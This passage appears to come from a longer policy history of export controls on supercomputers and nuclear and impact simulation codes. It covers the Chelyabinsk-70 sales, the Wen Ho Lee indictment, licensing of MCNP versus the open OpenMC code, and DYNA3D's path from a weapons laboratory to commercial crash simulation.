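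Silicon Graphics' customer was the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics, also known as Chelyabinsk-70. Edward McCracken, who headed the company, said that Russian officials had described the work as environmental science. He admitted serious errors of judgement and called his company naive. The company could have quickly checked what the institute did, because the Commerce Department had listed it as a nuclear weapons design facility in a 1995 handbook for exporters, and the institute's own website mentioned its work on nuclear explosives.

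Gary Milhollin, who campaigned for strict controls and had defended the refusal of India's second Cray, told Congress that the government had created a "dishonor system" in which exporters made money by not looking. He added that Washington would probably never have learned of the sales if Mikhailov hadn't boasted about them. William Reinsch, the Commerce under secretary, answered a year later that the rules were clear and the sales had broken them. He was right about the law, as the fines show. But Milhollin's complaint was about detection, and if these sales came to light only because a minister boasted about them, there may have been others that nobody discovered.

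Earlier controls had also relied on exporters. *High-Performance Computing*, the 1994 American and Russian study whose authors included the head of computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, attributed much of the controls' success to self-policing by Western companies. These companies turned away suspect customers because they feared prosecution, losses and bad publicity. The study expressed doubt that any civilian authority in Russia could take over this policing, because hardship was driving people and organisations to get around regulations to survive.

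By 1996, companies had to submit customers' names to officials less often. Johnson testified that licence applications for fast computers fell from 459 in fiscal year 1995 to 125 in 1997. Approvals fell faster still, which suggests that routine sales no longer went through licensing while doubtful ones still did. Hewlett-Packard applied for a licence, and officials refused it because they saw that the buyer was Minatom. Silicon Graphics decided that it did not need to apply, so no official saw its customer's name.

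Licensing depends on officials recognising dangerous buyers, and it also failed at times. A 1994 GAO audit of licences granted between 1985 and 1992 found that the Commerce Department did not always refer nuclear-related applications to the Energy Department, as its regulations required. In 1988 the government approved the export of computers to Iraq that Iraqi engineers may later have used in nuclear weapons design.

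### Checks after delivery

An inspection might have caught the Russian sales. Inspectors could confirm little more than a machine's location, but finding one at Chelyabinsk-70 would have been enough to expose the sale.

Few visits took place. Embassy staff made most of them, and the 1994 audit found that the government often sent foreign nationals unsupervised. In January 1998 the Republican majority of a Senate subcommittee reported that no supercomputer exported to China had received a check before licensing or after delivery. Roger Majak, a senior Commerce official, admitted that month that he was not satisfied with the access China gave. A new agreement in June let American officials request visits, but Chinese officials had to approve each one and accompanied the Americans.

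Reinsch said that by September 1998 his staff had made about 66 visits to computers in third-tier countries, and that all but one had turned out well. The exception was not in China. He objected to a new legal requirement to visit every machine because the manufacturer's engineers had often been there within the previous few weeks, and because he would rather send inspectors to the doubtful buyers.

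The number of machines grew quickly. GAO counted the computers above 2,000 MTOPS that the government approved for export to third-tier countries between November 1997 and August 1999. It also identified which sales between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS had needed a licence, since that requirement was a sign that the buyer or the use might be sensitive.

| Country | Computers approved | Licensed sales, possibly sensitive | Share |
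|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1,924 | 48 | 2.5% |
| Russia | 503 | 3 | 0.6% |
| Israel | 458 | 4 | 0.9% |
| India | 113 | 79 | 70% |
| Pakistan | 0 | 0 | – |
| Whole tier | 4,092 | 141 | 3.4% |

These are approvals, so actual deliveries may have been lower, and some were for processors to upgrade existing machines. India's share is probably so high because the United States put many Indian organisations on the Entity List after the nuclear tests of May 1998. The low Russian share could mean either that almost all Russian buyers were harmless or that officials recognised few of those that weren't.

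Reinsch estimated that sending one inspector to visit 20 computers over six weeks would cost $30,000 to $40,000 in travel. At that rate, visiting all 4,092 machines would have cost $6 million to $8 million, slightly less than IBM's fine, and required about 13 inspectors traveling full-time for the whole 21 months. That would have been hard for a small agency but not impossible. Access was the harder problem, since the host government could refuse it.

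### The law of November 1997

Congress responded to the Russian and Chinese cases with the advance-notice rule in the defence act for fiscal year 1998. Floyd Spence, the Republican chairman of the House National Security Committee, and Ronald Dellums, its senior Democrat, sponsored the rule. Samuel Berger, the President's national security adviser, threatened a veto, but the White House backed down and President Clinton signed the act on 18 November 1997.

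Each notice went to the Departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. If any of them objected within ten days, the company needed a licence.

The act's notice requirement dealt directly with what had gone wrong at Chelyabinsk-70. It would have sent the institute's name to the Energy Department, which ran the American weapons laboratories and could be expected to know their Russian counterparts. In the first months agencies objected to about 15 or 16 per cent of notices. Commerce returned most of the resulting applications because they lacked information, and many companies did not try again. Reinsch could not tell whether those sales had been suspicious or had just become too much trouble. The companies GAO asked could not name a sale lost to the notice requirement.

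The rule for checks was harder to write. A draft in January 1998 would have let buyers report on their own use of the computer. According to Johnston, it set no penalty for failing to report and required no follow-up if the machine later moved. Milhollin compared it to the card that comes with a blender. A computer executive still called the draft "wacko" because it tried to impose duties on foreign companies outside the United States.

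### What a first weapon requires

Whether all this effort protected anything depends on how much the computers added. In 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore began the Nth Country Experiment, named for whichever state got the bomb next, to test what a newcomer could do without secrets. The laboratory recruited three young physicists with recent doctorates and no weapons experience, and asked them to produce a credible design for a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources, with basic computing and technical help. When they wanted to run an experiment, they described it on paper and the laboratory's specialists told them what the result would have been.

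The project ended in 1967, after about three person-years of work. The laboratory judged the design credible. It kept the report secret for decades and released a heavily censored version in 2003.

The fastest computer in 1964 did about three million arithmetic operations a second. The machines at Chelyabinsk-70 were rated more than a thousand times as high, although the two measures differ. If three beginners could reach a credible design with mid-1960s computers, no control threshold of the 1990s could have kept a government with competent physicists from doing the same.

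The experiment has limits as evidence. The physicists had American training, a good library and reliable answers to their experimental questions. A real newcomer would have had to run experiments to get those answers. Nobody built the device, so the laboratory tested only whether outsiders could design a weapon.

In *Some Myths About High Performance Computers and Their Role in the Manufacture of Nuclear Weapons* (1990), Jack Worlton, a computing specialist who had worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, similarly argued that supercomputers were not the bottleneck in making nuclear weapons. He also distrusted the term "supercomputer", and Johnston quotes his remark that "a word that is used to mean everything means nothing".

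Reinsch made a similar case to the senators in 1998. He said engineers had designed the tanks, aircraft, missiles and ships then in the American arsenal on computers of less than 1,000 MTOPS, and had designed all the country's existing nuclear bombs with less computing power than that of many workstations. He thought that beyond a few hundred MTOPS, extra speed mattered less than programming skill, experience, manufacturing technique and good test data. He was defending his own department's decision to relax the controls, but his claim about the past is hard to dispute, since the arsenal was older than the fast machines.

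GAO objected that the Defense Department listed high-performance computing as an "enabling technology" for modern warfare. Reinsch replied that an enabling technology is not a choke point. A faster computer may help with hundreds of military tasks, but withholding it stops only the programs that can't continue without it.

### What computers add to an advanced arsenal

The House Select Committee on China, often called the Cox Committee after its chairman, Christopher Cox, was more worried. In 1999 it judged that China had been using high-performance computers for nuclear weapons work and that machines of 2,000 MTOPS or more could be useful for that work. The committee was concerned about how such machines might help a country that already had nuclear weapons and had agreed to stop testing them, though it accepted that they were not necessary to design a warhead.

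The materials in a weapon change as they age, and designers sometimes want to alter a weapon to fit a new missile. A country that tests can explode an old or altered weapon to find out whether it still works, but a country that doesn't test has to calculate. Its scientists first simulate a past test and compare the result with the measurements. If the two agree, they have some reason to trust the program for a similar weapon, though less reason the further the weapon departs from anything tested. Then they run the program many times, changing one uncertain value at a time, to see which uncertainties matter. A faster computer can do more of these runs and simulate the explosion in more detail.

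The committee's case weakens on the amount of detail in the simulations. It said that computers were critical for complete three-dimensional simulations, which would need a million MTOPS or more. The fastest computer the government approved for China between November 1997 and August 1999 was rated at 24,750 MTOPS, about a fortieth of that. Chelyabinsk-70's linked machines would have reached perhaps a seventieth. The committee thought that 2,000 to 10,000 MTOPS was useful for simpler two-dimensional simulations, but acknowledged that the precise benefit was unclear. So the machines American companies had sold fell in the range where the committee claimed the least benefit.

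A laboratory could link many machines to get closer to a million MTOPS, but the committee said that nobody had yet shown how much time and effort it would take to run large defence programs that way.

Worlton and the committee disagree much less once a first weapon is separated from an advanced one.

| Task | Main obstacle | What a faster computer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Building a first, simple weapon | Getting the nuclear material and engineering the device | Little, since ordinary machines are enough |
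| Developing an advanced weapon without tests | Lack of relevant test data | Possibly a lot, if the country has good data |
| Maintaining an arsenal already tested | Uncertainty about ageing parts | More runs and more detail, hence more confidence |

The Energy Department's 1998 study drew much the same distinction. The last two tasks are also where a country might use stolen design information or copied simulation codes, because both are most useful to people who can already run and check them.

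Russia belonged in the last row. It had inherited two experienced design laboratories and the records of more than 700 Soviet nuclear tests, and its scientists were used to slow machines. *High-Performance Computing*, whose authors were Russian, says that Soviet work on models and algorithms had made up for weak computers very successfully in high-priority work. A machine ten times as fast would cut a ten-day calculation to one day, which saves a good deal of time but does not make a new kind of weapon possible.

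Russian officials said they needed the computers to keep their stockpile safe and reliable after they stopped testing, while American critics feared new designs. Even an inspector in the room could not easily have told maintenance from new design, since the same program can check an old weapon or evaluate a modified one. Johnson told the Senate that GAO had not looked into the Russian sales because they were under investigation, and what the laboratories calculated on the machines is not public. Denying computers to a country that has given up testing also carries a risk. If it can't check its weapons by calculation, it has more reason to test them again, and new tests would give its designers better data than any computer could.

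### What computers cannot supply

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, meaning plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A country that wants to make its own must build enrichment plants, or reactors and chemical plants to extract the plutonium, which takes years and a lot of specialised equipment. The Manhattan Project, the wartime American program that built the first atomic bombs, spent about four-fifths of its money on the plants that made fissile material and around 4 per cent on Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs.

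The histories of Pakistan and Iraq fit the view that new nuclear states are delayed by the difficulty of producing nuclear material rather than by their calculations. Pakistan could not buy a Cray, but it enriched uranium in centrifuges and had tested weapons by 1998. Iraq received American computers in the late 1980s and spent heavily on enrichment, but it had not made enough material for a single weapon when the Gulf War of 1991 ended the effort. Two cases cannot prove a rule, and Iraq also had engineering problems. International practice followed the same view. Reinsch pointed out that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear export controls, did not think computers important enough to control. Its lists concentrate on nuclear material and the equipment for making it.

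A shortage of fissile material therefore limited what a newcomer could do with an exported computer, however fast. It did not limit Russia, which had hundreds of tonnes, or China, which had been making its own for decades. The limit would also have disappeared if someone had stolen or bought enough for a weapon, a real worry in Russia in the 1990s, when guards at some nuclear sites went unpaid. The remaining obstacle would then have been the design and engineering, and the Nth Country Experiment suggests that computer controls would have done little to make the design harder.

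Conventional weapons have no bottleneck comparable to uranium enrichment. GAO noted that American engineers used computers of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS to design a new strike aircraft and develop sensors for finding submarines. A country with good factories and engineers could use such machines for similar projects, so the case for controlling computers was stronger for conventional weapons than for a first nuclear weapon.

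## Nuclear design codes: secret programs and licensed ones

A weapons laboratory with a fast computer still needs a simulation code to run on it. American officials have controlled nuclear codes since the early Cold War, based on the code's subject and who wants it rather than on computing speed. Some of these rules stop applying once the code is public.

### What a design code consists of

In December 1999 a federal grand jury charged Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, with mishandling such codes. The indictment, *United States of America vs. Wen Ho Lee* in the US District Court for the District of New Mexico, defines the codes' main parts for non-physicists.

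The source code is the program as people write and read it, and it calculates a physical event. A weapon code contains several packages, each for one kind of physics, such as how material flows or how neutrons travel. The data files describe how materials behave, for example how likely a material is to absorb a neutron. The input file describes one weapon before it explodes, including its exact dimensions and materials.

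Designers also need measurements from past tests to compare with the code's predictions. One program in the Lee case existed only to make this comparison.

The shelf bracket also needed a program, data on the steel, an input file and a test bench, but an engineer can get more data by breaking another bracket in an afternoon. The United States exploded more than a thousand nuclear devices between 1945 and 1992, and no foreign laboratory can repeat those tests to get the measurements.

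### The law on nuclear information

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 protects the secret part of this work as Restricted Data. The term covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (essentially plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, except what officials have declassified. Access requires a government clearance.

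The definition does not require that the government produced the data, so officials have argued that a private person's ideas about weapon design are secret from the start. Livermore classified the work of the three young physicists in the Nth Country Experiment even though they had used only public sources, but they were working for the laboratory. In 1979 the government tried to apply this principle to outsiders when it sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb compiled from open sources. A judge blocked the article for several months, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, and no appeals court ruled on the question.

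Most nuclear technology is not secret, and the Energy Department controls it through a rule called Part 810. Americans need authorization to give foreigners nuclear technology or help with nuclear activities. The rule covers civilian power reactors because they produce plutonium as a by-product. A general authorization covers most transfers to countries on an approved list, so a company can make them without specific approval but must report them. For other countries, and for sensitive technology such as enrichment, the Secretary of Energy must approve the specific transfer. The list changes with foreign policy. The department's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2025) added the Philippines and Singapore, and the law firm Morgan Lewis reports that Thailand was added in May 2026.

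Under Part 810, technology can be exported without leaving the country. The Department of Energy's *PART 810 Frequently Asked Questions* explains that disclosing reactor technology to a Chinese citizen in the United States counts as an export to China.

Part 810 does not apply to published information or to the results of research that scientists ordinarily publish. Public information was within the rule's scope, under a general authorization, until the Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2015) exempted it entirely, according to National Law Review. The exemption may not cover advice. The Department of Energy warns that an analysis of public information can still need authorization if the analysis itself is not public, so an engineer who can send a published reactor study to anyone may need permission to explain privately how to apply it.

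Internationally, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists cover nuclear material and equipment, as well as certain dual-use goods, related know-how and some software.

| Control | What it covers | Who may have access | Information already public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data | Weapon design, production of special nuclear material, its use for energy | People with clearance | Stays restricted until officials declassify it |
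| Part 810 | Nuclear technology and assistance to foreigners | Most recipients in approved countries; others by specific approval | Exempt |
| Suppliers' lists | Nuclear and certain dual-use goods, with related know-how | Buyers licensed by a member government | Exempt |

In *Zero Based Regulating* (2026), the Department of Energy proposed expiry dates for many of its rules. Two of the parts on classified information would lapse after five years unless the Secretary extended them. Part 810 is not listed, and Restricted Data would remain a legal category because the statute defines it.

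### The files Wen Ho Lee copied

Lee worked from 1980 to 1998 in the Los Alamos division that designs thermonuclear weapons. According to an affidavit by FBI agent Lowe, Lee said he had worked on five codes of the same mathematical type, two of which were classified because they were used to develop nuclear weapons. Classification therefore depended on a code's use, not its mathematics. DYNA3D, which car makers adopted for crash simulation, is a public code of the same mathematical type.

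Los Alamos kept classified work on a secure computer network, separate from an open one. The indictment says that in 1993 and 1994 Lee gathered classified files, marked them as unclassified, moved them to the open network and copied them onto portable tapes. He made another tape in 1997. Prosecutors identified 19 archives on the open network and rated 15 of them Secret and four Confidential. The archives included:

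- complete source code for several weapon design programs;
- data files on the behaviour of materials;
- input files describing real weapons, 23 of them in a single archive;
- ordinary utilities and other unclassified files, which made up 42 of the 55 items in one archive.

One of the design programs was written for Sun workstations, a type of desktop computer that export officials had largely given up controlling. It lacked some of the physics in the Cray version but was ready to run.

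The indictment lists ten tapes that could each hold 150 megabytes, so together they held at most 1.5 gigabytes. A cleared employee could carry them out in a bag, whereas nobody could have moved a Cray supercomputer in secret. The secrecy rules depended on employees obeying them, and the laboratory discovered the copying only years later. Seven tapes were still missing at the time of the indictment. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Prosecutors Raise Stakes in Nuclear Secrets Case*, a Los Alamos computer expert testified that hackers of modest skill could have reached the files on the open network.

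Lee faced 59 counts under four provisions, two of them from the Atomic Energy Act. Prosecutors alleged that he meant to injure the United States and help a foreign nation, but they did not charge him with giving the files to anyone. Lee said he had wanted backup copies of his work. On 13 September 2000, after nine months in jail without bail, he pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully retaining national defence information. The government dropped the other 58, and the judge apologised to Lee for the way it had held him.

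The Congressional Research Service's *China* describes the information as "not classified at the time", which contradicts the indictment. Much of the disagreement is about how the files were labeled. Los Alamos had labeled many of them "protect as restricted data", a category for computer files that nobody had yet reviewed, and officials gave them formal classification levels after Lee's dismissal.

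### What the files were worth

Stephen Younger, who ran the nuclear weapons programme at Los Alamos, testified for the prosecution at Lee's bail hearing. Specter (2000), in *Report on the Investigation of Espionage Allegations Against Dr. Wen Ho Lee*, quotes him as saying that the codes, data and input file, "combined with someone that knew how to use them", could "change the global strategic balance". The FBI director's *Statement for the Record* added that the files represented about 50 years of work costing hundreds of billions of dollars. That sum is what the United States spent, and a thief's gain may have been very different.

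Experts for the defence disagreed. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, said that China's possession of the codes would have little or no effect on the nuclear balance. John Richter, a veteran weapon designer, testified that nearly all the underlying science was already public. The plea ended the case before a trial could test any of these opinions.

The two sides disagreed less than it seemed, because Younger's warning assumed an experienced user. A country without its own test data could run the source code but would have trouble telling a good prediction from a bad one when it changed a design. It would also need fissile material. China had its own designers and some test data, so it could have checked the programs and learned from them. Agnew could still be right, since China already had a working arsenal and could have improved its calculations without changing the balance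 of power.

Input files are a partial exception, because someone who reads a file describing a successfully tested weapon learns a design that worked, even without running the program.

### MCNP and its approved users

Los Alamos also developed MCNP (Monte Carlo N-Particle), a code that calculates how neutrons and other particles travel through matter. Engineers use it to design reactors and shielding, and medical physicists use it to estimate radiation doses. It covers one part of the physics in a weapon code, and it is not secret.

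The program follows one particle at a time, using random numbers to choose how far it flies before it hits an atom and what happens then, with the odds taken from measured data. If a hospital wants to know how much radiation will pass through a wall, and 100 of 10,000 simulated particles get through, the estimate is 1 per cent, with a typical error of about a tenth of that figure. Reducing the error to a hundredth of the estimate takes 100 times as many particles, or a million. No particle's path in such a calculation depends on another's, so a cluster handles it well and a threshold on computer speed would hardly have restricted it.

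The government controls who can use MCNP. The Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory distributes the code under Part 810, and each licence allows one person to use one version for a stated purpose while working for a named organisation. This is an early case of managed access, which means giving a tool, or its riskier functions, only to vetted users.

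The Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC) licenses its software under strict conditions, according to its newsletter (2026). Staff reject applicants who say only that they want the software for research or teaching. System administrators need their own licences even if they never run the program, and anyone who hosts it on a shared computer must submit a list of users every year. Citizens of countries not on the approved list need specific approval. Some of them can use RSICC software only on the center's own secure server, so they never hold a copy.

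According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *How To Get The MCNP Code*, American citizens may request either the source code or the executable, which runs but is hard to read or alter. The laboratory advises others to generally request the executable to avoid delays. A well-prepared student application typically takes two weeks.

MCNP is widely distributed for a controlled nuclear technology. Valentine (2024), in *Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)*, counted more than 28,000 copies distributed since 2010, including 3,029 in fiscal year 2024. The center keeps customer records, which the FBI, federal prosecutors and the Energy Department's inspector general have used in investigations. Valentine, who directs RSICC, does not say what those investigations found.

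RSICC justifies the controls on the grounds that software is an "enabling technology" that can aid proliferation, as Valentine puts it in another presentation. Reinsch's distinction between an enabling technology and a choke point matters here because MCNP has substitutes.

### An open code for the same calculations

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released OpenMC in the early 2010s. It tracks particles with the same random method, and anyone may download, use and alter it. *Time-dependent Monte Carlo in fissile systems with beta-delayed neutron precursors* (2021) describes a typical use, in which a researcher modelled an Argentine research reactor in OpenMC, compared the result with measurements and with MCNP's result, and then added functions to the code without needing permission.

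OpenMC's speed is comparable too. *Performance Portable Monte Carlo Particle Transport on Intel, NVIDIA, and AMD GPUs* (2024) timed four codes, including MCNP, on ordinary processors, and OpenMC was within about 35 per cent of the fastest, which the paper does not name. The comparison used a single reactor problem and left out the recording of results, but it rules out a large speed penalty for OpenMC on that problem.

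Some researchers choose OpenMC because of the controls on its rivals. *PyNMC* (2026) describes a program that simulates neutron multiplicity counting, a technique inspectors use to measure plutonium. The program is built on OpenMC, and the paper lists freedom from licensing and export-control barriers among its advantages over an MCNP-based alternative. The controls on MCNP, which are meant to prevent proliferation, gave people working on detection a reason to use a different code.

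RSICC still has a waiting list despite OpenMC. According to Valentine's quarterly figures, the center distributed 1,682 copies of MCNP in fiscal year 2023 and nearly twice as many the next year. He attributes growth in demand to larger nuclear engineering departments and new versions of the codes. Many users have reasons to stay with MCNP, such as old input files or a regulator who knows the program.

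The Energy Department has extended Part 810 to SCALE, a set of nuclear safety programs from Oak Ridge. According to RSICC's newsletter, this happened in February 2023, but Valentine's slides from December 2024 still described it as under consideration. OpenMC had been public for about ten years by either date.

Approving users still gives investigators a record of who asked for MCNP and why, and it can keep the American source code and technical support from a suspect laboratory. A refusal may also slow the laboratory if its staff know only MCNP. It does not prevent the laboratory from calculating how neutrons travel, and the records will not include anyone who downloads OpenMC instead. No published figures show how many dangerous applicants RSICC has turned away, so the benefit is hard to weigh against the delays for thousands of ordinary users.

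Part 810 may achieve more by controlling assistance. An American expert who privately helps a foreign reactor project use OpenMC may need authorization even though the program is public.

### Whether the program or the data carries the hazard

The history of OpenMC suggests that source code is the more replaceable part. A university group could write a transport code from published physics and check it against published experiments. Los Alamos ordinarily includes nuclear data and validation problems in the MCNP package, but much of the underlying civilian data is public. The laboratory also publishes reports comparing MCNP's results with experiments, such as *MCNP® Code Version 6.3.1*. The government has changed its position on how much of this material to release. In November 2001, export-control officials had the MCNP manual removed from public websites, according to an old Los Alamos web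 page, but the Energy Department's public database now lists a recent edition.

Programmers could write a weapon code's equations for an explosion at a desk, but not the measurements that show where those equations go wrong. Connecting an optimizer to an unchecked weapon code would make this problem worse, because without tests nobody could tell which of the optimizer's designs worked only in the simulation.

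Program and data are not always separate, however. According to the indictment, one of Lee's source codes contained adjustment factors derived from weapons the United States had tested. Anyone who copied that program also copied some of what its developers had learned from the tests. The stronger claim is therefore about validation, whether the information from tests is in a separate data file or in the source code.

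Keeping validation data secret works for nuclear weapons because few governments have run full tests and outsiders cannot easily repeat them. Secrecy would protect much less in a field where a user can check a design on a laboratory bench.

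## DYNA3D: a weapons-laboratory code that became a car-crash simulator

Engineers can check a simulated car crash against a real one, so programs that simulate impacts depend far less on secret test data than nuclear design codes do. The best known of these programs, DYNA3D, came from the Livermore weapons laboratory, which put it in the public domain in 1978.

### A bomb that had to survive its landing

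In the mid-1970s Livermore was developing a nuclear bomb for low-flying aircraft. The bomb had to hit the ground without exploding so that the pilot could get away (*The Christian Science Monitor*, "Making jet engines fail, life jackets float, and cars crash by computer," 1994). It would land at about the speed of a fast car, and no available program could simulate that in three dimensions (Benson, *The History of LS-DYNA*, 2007). John Hallquist, a mechanical engineer at the laboratory, wrote one. Its first version had 5,000 lines, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Big Ideas Labs Looks at DYNA3D* (2024). The laboratory issued a manual for public distribution in August 1976. The bomb project ended, but Hallquist kept working on the program.

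Benson writes that someone in France then asked for the source code, and that Livermore released it without restrictions in 1978. He joined the laboratory only in 1984, so his account is second-hand, and he does not say who asked or why Livermore imposed no restrictions. The Monitor's report gives some of the reasons. Livermore's weapon simulations were classified but the program was not, so the laboratory could release it without declassifying anything. Jerry Goudreau, who headed the group responsible for such methods, also wanted companies to test it, and the weapon engineers got a better program as a result.

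A faster version for the Cray-1 supercomputer followed in 1979 and attracted users in Europe and Japan, including the jet engine maker Rolls-Royce. Companies asked whether they could sell their own versions, and a laboratory lawyer always sent a letter of permission, although Benson says they didn't legally need one. *DYNA3D, INGRID, and TAURUS* (Benson, Hallquist and Stillman, 1985) presented the program as part of a system for designing cars that protect people in a crash. By 1988 Livermore had mailed about 600 tapes of DYNA3D and its companion programs, and Hallquist had advised about 60 companies and organisations. The Energy Department encouraged such consulting at the time.

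Hallquist left Livermore at the start of 1989 to build up his own firm, Livermore Software Technology Corporation (LSTC). Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Fifteen scientists, engineers to be inducted into LLNL entrepreneurs hall of fame* (2012) dates the firm to 1987, so he may have founded it before he resigned. LSTC developed the public version of DYNA3D into a commercial program, LS-DYNA, and Livermore stopped putting new versions of DYNA3D in the public domain. The engineering software company Ansys bought LSTC for $779.9 million (Ansys, 2019). Synopsys, which makes software for designing computer chips, has owned LS-DYNA since it completed its purchase of Ansys on 17 July 2025 (Synopsys, 2025).

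### How the program crashes a car

To simulate a car hitting a barrier, an engineer first divides the car's body into a mesh of small pieces called elements, most of them little tiles of sheet metal joined at their corners. The program gives each corner a share of the car's mass and a starting speed. Then it repeats four operations:

1. It works out from the positions of the corners how far each element has stretched, bent or buckled.
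2. It converts that distortion into stress with a material model, which is a formula containing measured constants for a particular steel, plastic or foam.
3. It converts the stresses into forces on the corners, and adds a force wherever the car touches the barrier or folds against itself.
4. It divides the force on each corner by the corner's mass to get an acceleration, and moves the corner accordingly for one very short time step.

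Engineers call this an explicit method because each step uses only quantities already known from the step before. The last operation, in its simplest form, is:

new speed = old speed − (force ÷ mass) × time step

new position = old position + new speed × time step

A rough version of the calculation treats the whole car as one lump of 1,000 kilograms with a front that crumples. The car reaches the barrier at 15 metres a second (54 km/h), and the front pushes back with a constant 250,000 newtons, so the car decelerates at 250 metres per second squared. With a time step of a thousandth of a second, the first step cuts the speed to 14.75 metres a second and moves the car forward 14.75 millimetres. After 60 steps the car has stopped and its front is about 44 centimetres shorter. The exact answer is 45 centimetres, and smaller time steps give a result closer to that.

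A real mesh needs much shorter time steps. Each step must be shorter than the time sound takes to cross the smallest element, or the errors grow until the result is useless. Sound travels through steel at about 5,000 metres a second, so an element 5 millimetres wide allows a step of about a millionth of a second, and a crash lasting a tenth of a second takes about 100,000 steps. Halving the width of the tiles quadruples their number and doubles the number of steps, so the simulation takes eight times as much computation.

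This made early crash simulation a job for supercomputers. The first full-car model, in 1986, had 3,439 elements, and by 2005 typical models had more than a million. Benson describes one with 1,048,576 elements that ran for 437,564 steps, or about 459 billion element calculations. It took 5 hours 27 minutes on 128 processors and 32 minutes on 2,048, so 16 times as many processors made it about ten times as fast. The processors exchange forces only where their parts of the car meet, which suits clusters, and according to Benson all crash simulations ran on clusters by 2007. *Safety Simulation Sets Speed Record* (Trader, 2014) reports that a Cray simulated a two-car collision with 2.4 million elements in under 1,000 seconds.

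In the 1980s, the United States gave DYNA3D to anyone who asked but posted guards around the Crays that could run it fastest. A foreign laboratory could have had the code for years before it had a computer fast enough to run it well, though clusters later removed most of that obstacle.

### The input file makes it a car

Those four operations are not specific to cars. In the rough example, the user supplies the mass, the speed and the resisting force. A user who enters the mass and shape of a beer can, the constants for aluminium and the speed of a fall from a shelf gets a simulation of a dropped can. Livermore lists the design of cans and bird strikes on jet engines among the program's uses, and the Monitor describes British consultants who planned to model a lifeboat falling about 20 metres from an oil platform. The program performs the same operations on a weapon engineer's input file.

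Improvements made for one kind of user also reach the others. Benson added a way to detect when sheet metal folds against itself, which crash models need because a car's front crumples. He and Hallquist first used rigid parts, which save computing time because they move without deforming, to simulate factories pressing metal into shape. Livermore still maintains DYNA3D for its own work, and *Implementation of Plot File Testing in the DYNA3D/ParaDyn Software Quality Assurance Suite* (Zywicz and Hathaway, 2021) came from the laboratory's Defense Technologies Engineering Division.

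The material models are harder to transfer. In 1999 Paul DuBois, a crash simulation specialist whom Benson quotes, thought the main obstacle to reliable predictions was the use of materials other than steel, because good models of plastics, foams and brittle failure did not exist. Benson said eight years later that many of these problems remained. Engineers obtain the missing constants by breaking samples and crashing cars, then adjust the model until it matches the measurements. A designer of armour or missile casings also needs measurements but can make many of them on an ordinary test range.

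The simulator also became part of an optimizer. LSTC shipped LS-DYNA with LS-OPT, a program that automates the search for better designs, at no extra charge. A car engineer might use it to vary the thickness of 20 panels and search for the lightest car that keeps the passengers' deceleration under a chosen limit. Benson expected this kind of search to become widespread in crash work. In a report on 50 years of crash simulation, NAFEMS (2024), an association for engineering simulation, listed AI-driven design exploration among the coming trends.

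### Versions that stay inside

The Livermore and Sandia weapons laboratories keep some related programs to themselves or share them with only a small group of users. The table is based on Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Proprietary Software* and Sandia National Laboratories' *Sierra/SolidMechanics 5.20 ITAR Users' Guide*.

| Program | What it simulates | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| ParaDyn | Impacts; a version of DYNA3D for many processors | Livermore staff and Defense Department collaborators |
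| ALE3D | Impacts, explosions, fluids and heat | Defense and Energy Department laboratories and their contractors, under individual agreements |
| ALE3D4I | A special version of ALE3D | US companies and academics |
| Cheetah | The performance of explosives and propellants | Livermore staff and Defense Department partners |
| Sierra/SolidMechanics, alternate versions | Impacts, with added models for blast and extreme conditions | Organisations that comply with US arms-export rules |

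Livermore does not give reasons for its restrictions. The limit on ParaDyn is the hardest to explain as an attempt to withhold a capability, because LSTC was selling a version of LS-DYNA that ran on many processors at once, and most of its crash customers had switched to that version by 2006. The restriction protects Livermore's own version and whatever its engineers have added since 1989.

Sandia does give a reason, and its approach is narrower. It produces a standard version of its program and separate versions that add blast modelling and material models in which pressure depends on energy. The State Department regulates the separate versions under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American munitions rules. The June 2026 edition of Sandia's guide describes the same division (Sandia National Laboratories, 2026).

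A sensible place to draw this line is between models that calculate pressure from compression alone and models that also include energy. When a car crumples, the pressure inside a piece of steel depends almost entirely on how much the metal is compressed. Close to an explosion, the steel also gets hot enough to change the pressure, so a model has to include energy. Crash engineers can mostly do without such a model for a car body. The line still covers some civilian work. Livermore has used ALE3D, which includes explosives models, to help an aluminium manufacturer study cracks in hot-rolled slabs, and it offers industry a separate version of the program.

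Restricting a module works only if outsiders lack a substitute. Benson's history shows that the 1979 version of DYNA3D, from when Livermore still released the program publicly, already included explosives in its material library. LS-DYNA also lets users add their own material models. A competent team could therefore write much of what a laboratory leaves out of its standard version, though it would still have to measure the constants.

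Other impact codes are available to start from. The software company Altair (2022) released its crash simulator Radioss as open source, under the name OpenRadioss, after selling it for more than 30 years.

### How many crash tests the code replaced

The best-documented estimate of savings is modest. DuBois counted 150 Ford Mondeo prototypes crashed in Europe and the United States over five years, at an average of $250,000 each, and conservatively assumed that simulation could replace 30 per cent of them. Benson rounds the resulting nine cars a year to ten and values them at $2.5 million.

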